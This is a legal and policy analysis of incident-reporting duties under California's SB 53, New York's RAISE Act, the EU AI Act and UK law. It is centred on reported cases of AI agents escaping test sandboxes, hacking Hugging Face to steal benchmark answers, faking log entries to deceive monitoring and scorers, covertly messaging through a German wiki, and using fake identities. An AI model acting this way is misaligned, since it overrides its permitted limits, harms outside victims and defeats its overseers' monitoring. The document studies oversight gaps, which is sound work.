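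| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for the safety framework and audit |

From January 2027, a developer that operates nationally will in practice have three days to report. In California, a developer could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has finished deciding whether the event was one. New York's wording closes this loophole, because the three days start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one occurred, even if its lawyers have not reached a conclusion.

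None of these laws gives victims a right to sue over a missed report. The laws leave other legal duties in place, and states can also sue developers under general consumer law.

### Applying the fourth category to the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in injured nobody, and nothing suggests it caused damage close to a billion dollars. That rules out the first three categories, so whether OpenAI had to report depends on the fourth.

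#### On the facts public in July

OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had exploited a software flaw to escape the sandbox, then hacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Arnold and Llerena applied the fourth category to roughly those facts and found it uncertain whether each element was met.

The models arguably used deceptive techniques, because they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But exploiting a software flaw is closer to breaking in than to lying. The models may simply have used every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

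This category covers deception used against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The agents got out of the sandbox, which was certainly a control, but in July there was no public evidence that they used deception to do it. Deceiving outsiders does not count, so the category would also exclude what Claude Mythos 5 did in the British government's test, where it used fake identities to fool real people.

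The incident probably happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, but ExploitGym is designed to measure hacking skill on set targets, and it did not call for deceiving OpenAI or attacking a real company. SB 53's exclusion applies only to the fourth category, and only to tests designed to elicit that particular behaviour. Mission Local makes the exclusion sound broader by describing the law as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation".

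**Did the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest element to satisfy. The incident did limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass casualties. Most improvements in AI models increase the potential for serious harm to some degree, so greater ability alone can hardly be enough to satisfy it.

On these facts OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it had nothing to report.

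#### After the log findings in August

In late August, the METR and Redwood investigators reported the faked log entries and the agents' hopes of tricking OpenAI's scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, all the faked entries were small tests.

The first element now looks satisfied, because a false log entry is a deceptive technique in the ordinary sense. SB 53 refers to the technique, so it may not matter whether a model can intend to deceive.

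The log is one of the main ways a developer monitors its agents, so faking entries is clearly relevant to the second element. OpenAI could reply that an agent that checks whether it can fake an entry is not necessarily doing so to escape monitoring, and this argument has some force. It could also reply that nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning in these runs anyway, but that argument is weak because it would let a developer avoid reporting by not watching its models. Tricking the scorer also deceives the developer, but a scorer measures performance and may not count as a control or as monitoring.

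The new findings strengthen the case on the third element slightly, since nothing in ExploitGym called for forged logs.

The last element is still the most doubtful. The agents had done two of the three things that SB 53 lists in its definition of catastrophic risk, which supports reporting: they carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. The scale and speed of the attack also support reporting, and the fourth category requires only a demonstration of increased risk, not actual harm. The argument against reporting is that the deception itself must demonstrate the risk, and the attack would probably have gone just as well without the faked entries.

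On a fair reading of the August evidence, the first and third elements were met, the second probably was, and the fourth may or may not have been. A cautious developer would have filed a report.

OpenAI's deadline would depend on the state and on when it discovered the incident. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and a 15-day deadline counted from then would fall on 4 August. If it first learned about the faked entries from the investigators in late August, it could argue that it discovered the incident then and had until mid-September to report it. If New York's law had been in force and OpenAI had known enough on 20 July to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, its deadline would have been 23 July, about a month before the best evidence of deception became public.

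### California's decision

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before the investigators published what they had found in the logs, so his judgement was based on roughly what was known in July.

It is unclear whether the office has reconsidered. After the investigators' report came out, Mission Local published a spokesperson's statement that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Mission Local added that the law had not covered the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

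The spokesperson's point is reasonable, since AI companies also have stolen laptops and phishing emails, and a small office would learn little about frontier models from reports about them. But a state could require reports only when a developer's own model breaks into someone else's system. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens" of recent cases in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and an emergency office could surely read that many short reports.

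### Why the definition is hard to apply

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer can't tell whether to report an incident until it knows the results of an investigation, which the report itself might have prompted. The developer must decide whether its model deceived it and whether the deception shows greater catastrophic risk, and both are questions a government would want a report to help answer.

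In the Hugging Face case, the best evidence of deception came from outsiders who could read the agents' transcripts only because OpenAI let them. They published it after the 15-day reporting deadline had passed. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review reports but gives it no power of its own to demand logs or question staff, so the office depends on the developer's view of whether the definition applies.

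Developers also have a reason not to report doubtful cases. A developer must explain in its report why the incident qualifies. In a fourth-category case, that means stating in writing that the company's model deceived it in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk. The report is exempt from public records requests, but the exemption does not by itself prevent a court from ordering the company to give that statement to someone suing it. A developer that does not report a doubtful case risks a penalty of at most $1 million and would probably have a decent defence.

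Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. That is plausible, because the vetoed bill defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in any of several ways, including a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested. Nobody would have had to prove deception, but a developer would still have had to answer the most difficult question, which is whether the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

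New York's legislature passed a similar definition in 2025 and then dropped it. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final amendment aligned some of the act's key definitions with California's. This lets developers use one test in every state, but an incident that falls outside California's definition will usually fall outside the other two laws as well.

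### Proposals to change the reporting rules

Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold for reporting, requiring reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. More generally, they want reporting to depend on whether an event would change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face break-in meets all three criteria. An incident would no longer have to involve deception to be reportable, though deception would still be enough.

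"Unexpected" is a vague word to attach a penalty to. A simpler trigger, such as whether a model entered a system without permission, would be easier to enforce because a developer can usually tell whether that happened, even if it doesn't know why. Arnold and Llerena would limit the reporting burden by requiring a brief report for a wide range of events and a detailed one only for the narrow categories in today's laws. SB 53's whistleblower chapter already has a slightly lower trigger, which covers unauthorised access to a model's weights if it leads to property damage, even if nobody is injured.

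**Near-miss and periodic reports.** Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report many events periodically rather than within days, in anonymised and combined form, so that companies are not punished for finding their own problems. If an urgent report would interfere with containing an incident, a developer could send a brief notice first and the details later.

In a quarterly report at the end of June, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have told California about the agents that got around restrictions and used a stranger's credential in May. Staff at Cal OES might not have recognised the danger, though, since OpenAI's own managers did not.

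The summaries that large developers already send Cal OES could include this information, but they cover only assessments that a developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule rewards companies for assessing less, or less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a large developer to follow its own framework for assessing the risks of internal use, but the developer writes that framework.

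They would also let states share more. California restricts reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, while New York's office may send its summaries to other government bodies. The federal government has far more expertise in national security than a state emergency office, so it makes little sense to withhold the most worrying reports from federal officials.

**Coverage of unreleased models.** SB 53's reporting duty already applies to unreleased frontier models, and the reporting form has a line for internal use. But a model early in its training may not yet have used 10^26 operations, so it may not count as a frontier model. Developers also have to publish a model's risk assessments only when they release it, so a prototype that never becomes a product, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, may never get a public report. Arnold and Llerena want transparency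 laws to focus more on unreleased models, which are often more capable than released ones and run with fewer safeguards.

A regulator with rulemaking power can adjust the reporting triggers as incidents change. California gave Cal OES this power only to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of the state's own. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but this requirement does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

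New York is better placed to expand reporting. Its new office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements, including what developers must provide after a critical safety incident. The office probably could not change the four categories of incident, because the statute sets them, but it might be able to require near-miss reports under another name.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once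 fought*, OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

This is a much better trigger than the current one. It would clearly have covered the Hugging Face incident, and a developer could apply it without deciding whether a model had been deceptive. The word "could" might also cover near misses. But the trigger would leave out the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, which involved no third party, and the false murder tip in Philadelphia, which didn't bypass any security. The proposal is also mainly about monitoring, so legislators would have to add a duty to report what the monitoring finds.

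Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI made the same argument in 2025 while pushing for fewer state requirements. The concern is reasonable for monitoring, which OpenAI says takes substantial engineering work and computing power, but it hardly applies to a short report. Legislators could address most of the concern by limiting the monitoring duty to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53 already does for its more expensive requirements.

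*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the basic approach of SB 53. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. A law that gathers evidence from developers and lets government check it helps them make better rules later. The paper nonetheless concludes that California must ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it treats the sorting of incident reports as an early choice that will shape the law for years. One co-author, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES.

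The argument for gathering evidence first is good, but it holds only if the evidence is collected. SB 53, at least as Cal OES applied it, did not require a report of the best-known AI incident of the law's first year.

### What has changed since

OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, probably too late for a bill. On 18 September, Newsom instead ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He had also recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. As the governor's office describes them, neither bill changes what developers must report.

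The agencies published their recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and Cal OES. They propose expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing throughout training and deployment, and giving the state power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Some supporters wanted Newsom to call a special session instead of waiting. New York's new office may be able to write its own rules before California expands reporting.

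## Reporting an incident in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI before any US state did. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted such a mandate, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's mandate is in its AI Act, whose rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act required it to.

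### What developers must report

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these harms:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

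This definition is much broader than the one in the US state laws. It would almost certainly cover an agent's theft of $900 million from bank accounts, which California's definition would miss. But it is also vague. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or describes them loosely, and that industry has complained about the confusion.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places the reporting duty on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, a developer that puts a model on the EU market. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national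 authorities.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The reporting deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Article 55 does not set a number of days. Under the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the time runs from when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

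| Harm | First report under the Code | First report under Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | 15 days |

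The first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of the model's role, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. If the developer lacks some of this information, it must say so in the report. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report must analyze the root cause and any safeguards that failed. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires a developer to correct an incomplete first report.

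The final report must also mention related patterns, such as data on near misses, but a near miss on its own does not require a report. Developers must keep incident records for at least five years.

The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* is cautious about whether this will hold in practice.

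Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show in some other way that it does. Meta therefore has the same basic duty as the others if it offers a model above the threshold in the EU, but it hasn't agreed that "without undue delay" means five days.

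### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, whether or not the underlying model is at the frontier. Providers of these systems report to national market surveillance authorities instead of the AI Office. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's 2025 draft guidance warns providers against overwriting data or modifying log files before an investigation. The guidance also gives a deployer that identifies a serious incident 24 hours to tell the provider.

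The EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026, though many guides still give 2 August 2026 as the date Article 73 takes effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for a related duty to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Article 73 depends on the same classification of systems, so in practice it should not require any reports before then either. Even if it had been in force, Article 73 would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because a test of hacking skill is not a high-risk use.

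### Enforcement and fines

The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the Office's main powers as requesting information, obtaining access to models and recalling them.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could face a fine of €600 million, while California can seek at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures.

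When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the duty to report already applied, but the AI Office could not yet punish anyone for ignoring it.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in cause the right kind of harm?

The agents ran code on 41 servers, but this may not amount to serious harm to property. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 lists factors for judging such harm, including the significance of the property and the permanence of the damage. Hugging Face still had its servers afterwards and could replace the stolen credentials. It could not undo the copying of its private code, but it is unclear whether a loss of confidentiality counts as harm to property. The draft is only a rough guide, since the European Commission (2025) states that the guidance does not cover Article 55.

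The exposure of users' private data is a better reason to report. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and if the data included personal details of people in the EU, the break-in probably led to an infringement of duties that protect that right. OpenAI could argue that those duties bind companies and not agents, but OpenAI ran the agents, and the definition also covers indirect harm.

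The Code's five-day category describes the event best because it expressly includes cyberattacks. However, Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches among its harms, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. The Code would set a deadline for reporting a break-in that exposed no personal data and did no lasting damage, but the Act might not require a report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* found that the Code left the criteria for reporting serious incidents unresolved.

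### Does the Act cover a test of an unreleased model?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions*, similarly excludes models that developers are still using for research or prototyping. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues from these exceptions that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting rules, since the test was internal, the model was unreleased, and Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market.

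This argument is strong for the research prototype but doesn't work for GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, pointed out that Sol was already available in Europe. OpenAI had removed Sol's usual protections for the test, but under the Code, a version with few or no safeguards counts as part of the same model. OpenAI might say that the prototype would have broken in without Sol's help, but that would be hard to prove because agents running on both models took part in the attack.

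The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test. The Act describes real-world testing as something a developer sets out to do, so its wording does not easily cover an accidental escape. Covering one would better fit the rule's purpose, because people outside the sandbox face the same danger whether or not anyone meant to expose them. The wording would more easily cover the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, which was run with internet access deliberately switched on.

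Signatories of the Code promise more than the Act requires: they commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which expressly includes development before release. But a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope, and the Commission would have trouble fining a company for breaking a promise about activity that the Act exempts.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. That seems right, because OpenAI's duty depended heavily on its choice to test a commercial model alongside the prototype. If it had tested the prototype alone, the same attack might have created no duty. Küsters wants the Commission to close this gap through the Code, new guidance or a dedicated reporting channel. Guidance would be quickest,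 but only an amendment to the Act would settle the matter for companies that haven't signed the Code.

### When the time started to run

OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, so under the Code's five-day deadline its first report was due by 25 July. If the only relevant harm was to property or fundamental rights, OpenAI had until 4 August. It could not have delayed the first report to establish why the agents did it, because the root cause can be reported later.

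The updates matter more in this case. If OpenAI sent its first report on 21 July, the day of its public announcement, updates would have been due by 18 August and 15 September unless it had already resolved the incident. The September update would have had to include the faked log entries that outside investigators described in late August.

A developer has some control over when the updates stop. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. It does not require the AI Office to agree that the measures are good enough.

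### What the companies reported

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. OpenAI did not formally report another case, in which outside researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this, and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

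Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI told the European Commission that its agents had taken over a German website in the spring. The agents posted about 18,000 messages on the site, a dormant wiki, over two months. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote in September that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had confirmed receiving a report about the incident but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the case. If a report did arrive, its date matters because OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they spoke publicly.

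There is less evidence about Anthropic. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. The article's origin is unclear, and informing officials is not necessarily the same as filing a formal report. There is no public sign that Google or Meta notified the AI Office of their break-ins.

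### What the Commission has done

Regnier said in September that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. The AI Office then began to use its new powers, sending OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the office had found insufficient.

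Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. On security, the office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. These questions are about testing, so the Commission evidently believes it can ask them despite the research exemption.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, the questions included how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. The Commission still had to ask for a count, and outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, had discovered both the wiki and the RubyGems cases. Signatories to the Code are supposed to look for incidents in media reports, social media and research papers, but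 this only finds incidents that someone else has already noticed.

Several policy groups and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders asking the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what developers tell it. As of late November, the Commission was still gathering information and had not announced a fine.

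Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement. A report sent to the Commission within five days could therefore eventually help a US agency that had no right to demand one itself.

### The United Kingdom

The UK appears to have no law that specifically requires developers to report AI incidents. The *Government response on cyber security for AI* repeated a 2024 promise to place binding requirements on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The accompanying code of practice on AI cybersecurity is voluntary.

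Under general law, organisations that hold personal data must report certain breaches to the data protection regulator, and operators of essential services must report serious disruption. These duties fall mainly on the organisation that suffers the break-in. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a British company, that company might have had to report the attack while OpenAI did not. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the UK's basic hacking offence requires intent, so the police might not have had a clear offence to investigate.

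The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies instead on developers agreeing to let it test their models. It has excellent technical staff, and the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter cited its recruitment as an example for the AI Office. They also noted that AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce".

These agreements let AISI learn much about how a model behaves in AISI's own tests, which is how it discovered Mythos 5's misconduct towards real people and organisations without a report from Anthropic. But AISI has no general power to find out what happened in a developer's own tests or during internal use, and it cannot fine a developer for not disclosing an incident. The Mythos 5 case also raises a problem for any future British law. AISI would be an obvious body to receive incident reports, but it had itself given the model internet access, so the law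 would need to direct reports about AISI's own tests to another body.

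## Telling victims, investors and the public

Regulators keep most incident reports confidential, so a company that an AI agent has broken into is unlikely to learn about it from them. The company has to notice the break-in itself or hear from the developer. In the 2026 break-ins with known dates, developers told victims within days or weeks of discovering them, but Anthropic took months to discover its own cases.

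### Who learned what, and when

The early dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). DseWiki is the dormant German website that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or disclosed what |
| --- | --- |
| 2 June | A DseWiki moderator notices the agents' posts and starts deleting them as spam |
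| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog about a flaw that its agents found in JFrog's software |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detects the break-in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces it and says it has told law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins searching its own test records |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents also entered accounts on four other services |
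| 30 July | Anthropic announces three break-ins |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports what Claude Mythos 5 did in its test |
| Late August | OpenAI and the METR and Redwood team publish their reports; other researchers find the agents' messages on DseWiki |
| 4 September | Reuters reports the DseWiki incident |
| September | Anthropic announces a fourth break-in, from January |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six more incidents |
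| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report on unintended actions |

The delays in the next table are measured from the start of each incident. For Hugging Face, the start is 11 July, when agents first ran their own commands on its servers.

| Incident | Until the developer discovered it | Until the victim heard from the developer | Until publication |
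| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 9 days | 5 days (Hugging Face); 10 days (OpenAI) |
| DseWiki | Not known | Not known | 103 days |
| Anthropic's April break-ins | 3–4 months | 3–4 months or more | 3–4 months |
| Anthropic's January break-in | About 7 months | 7–8 months | About 8 months |
| Philadelphia tip | Not known | 81 days | 83 days |

Hugging Face was the quickest to notice. The break-in started on a Saturday, and one of the company's fixes was to make serious alerts reach staff within minutes "any day of the week". OpenAI was slower to notice but told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

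OpenAI was much less open about DseWiki. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks. Their sources also said that some investigators wanted a wider inquiry and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It added that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in the report on that incident.

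That is fair, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing separately. On 28 July OpenAI had said it had found no other activity of similar severity or scale, and mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations". Readers would not have guessed from this that agents had left thousands of messages on a stranger's website. OpenAI may not have known about the messages yet.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that after the Reuters story OpenAI described the wiki incident as a kind of misalignment it had already disclosed, and said the industry had no standard for reporting such events. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, objects that OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds the actual instances. OpenAI more or less conceded this, writing, according to Gizmodo, that it was "past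 time" to set standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models".

As a result, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it or drop it. Voluntary disclosure had already failed at least once. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

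Most legal deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they would not have shortened the longest delays in the table. A 72-hour deadline for Anthropic's January break-in would not have started until August. Fortune reported that the Philadelphia police called the delay over their tip unacceptable, and their complaint covered both the time Anthropic took to detect it and the time it took to tell them.

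### Who has to give notice of a data breach

Breach-notification laws mostly apply to the company that held the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that decides how and why to use personal data must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It need not report if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A company that only stores the data for a customer must tell the customer.

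California requires a business to tell residents within 30 days of discovering that an intruder has acquired their personal information. The law covers only certain kinds of information, such as a name with a social security number, or an email address with the password to an online account. It does not cover private source code, although the theft of source code was one of the more serious losses at Hugging Face.

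Neither law required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face anything. OpenAI might have had its own duty if its agents had brought back personal data, because it would then have had to decide what to do with the copies. The agents did copy a 731-megabyte private file into OpenAI's research environment, but the file belonged to a security benchmark and probably contained little personal data. However, American negligence law can require someone who has created a danger, even innocently, to take reasonable steps to limit it, and warning the victim is an obvious one.

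A victim's reporting deadlines can expire before it knows who attacked it. Hugging Face said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If it knew by then that the intruder had reached personal data covered by the GDPR, its 72 hours to notify the regulator would have ended by 19 July, a day before OpenAI told it that the intruders were probably OpenAI's own agents. Cameron points out in *The five-day gap* that such a company must take legally important decisions while somebody else holds the facts. The GDPR lets a company send information in stages, but the company must still judge the risk to people early on. That risk depends on whether the intruder is a criminal who means to sell their data or an agent trying to pass a test.

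Prompt notice would also have helped with the clean-up. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams. A developer could offer such access in its first call to a victim, along with a list of the credentials to replace.

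Companies in critical infrastructure, such as energy, hospitals and parts of the technology industry, may eventually have a US federal duty to report as well. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires covered companies to report a substantial incident to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later postponed its target date for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. A company should check whether the rule is in force before assuming that it has no duty. Under the proposal, the victim would again have to report the incident.

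### What investors are entitled to know

Companies listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" the company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. An accident can qualify. An agent's attack on another company meets the first part of this definition because the agent works through its developer's computers, but it may not meet the second part because the systems in danger belong to the other company.

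The Hugging Face incident would have met the definition if OpenAI had been a listed company, but only because the agents also took over OpenAI's own package server and research cluster. Anthropic's models went out through an open connection and do not seem to have tampered with Anthropic's systems, so their break-ins probably would not have met it. Oddly, a developer's duty to tell investors would then depend on whether its agents damaged the developer's own systems on the way to the victim's.

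A company's information systems include those it uses but does not own. A listed company that kept valuable data at Hugging Face might therefore have had to consider a filing about the break-in, even though the company had no part in the test.

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when their agents broke into other people's systems. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were already publicly traded. The cost of a break-in at one other business is unlikely to be material for companies of their size, but a lawsuit or an order to withdraw a major model could be.

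Investors have other protections. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). The warning is accurate, and it protects Anthropic if shareholders later claim they weren't told. But a general warning offers less protection once the event has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet over filings that presented a security risk as hypothetical after Google had found a flaw exposing users' data. If a developer warns that its agents "could" break into other companies' systems, it should also disclose any break-ins that have already happened.

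### Naming the victims

OpenAI's technical report names Hugging Face, which had already disclosed the incident publicly, and Modal, which supplied a statement that the agents had not compromised its platform. It calls another affected company, where the agents had used one customer's account to store files, "Organization 1". OpenAI found no wider damage there.

Withholding the victim's name seems reasonable in this case, because publishing it would have embarrassed a company that had done nothing wrong and perhaps drawn other attackers. The argument is weaker when an agent has taken data belonging to the victim's customers, who cannot protect themselves without knowing where the break-in happened. A developer could tell the victim first and let it announce the breach by a set date, after which the developer would tell the customers itself.

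Notifications can miss the owners of misused accounts. In July OpenAI said it would notify "service owners" directly, so someone whose exposed password an agent had used would find out only if the service passed the message on. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic said it had notified all affected parties.

### Hugging Face's demands

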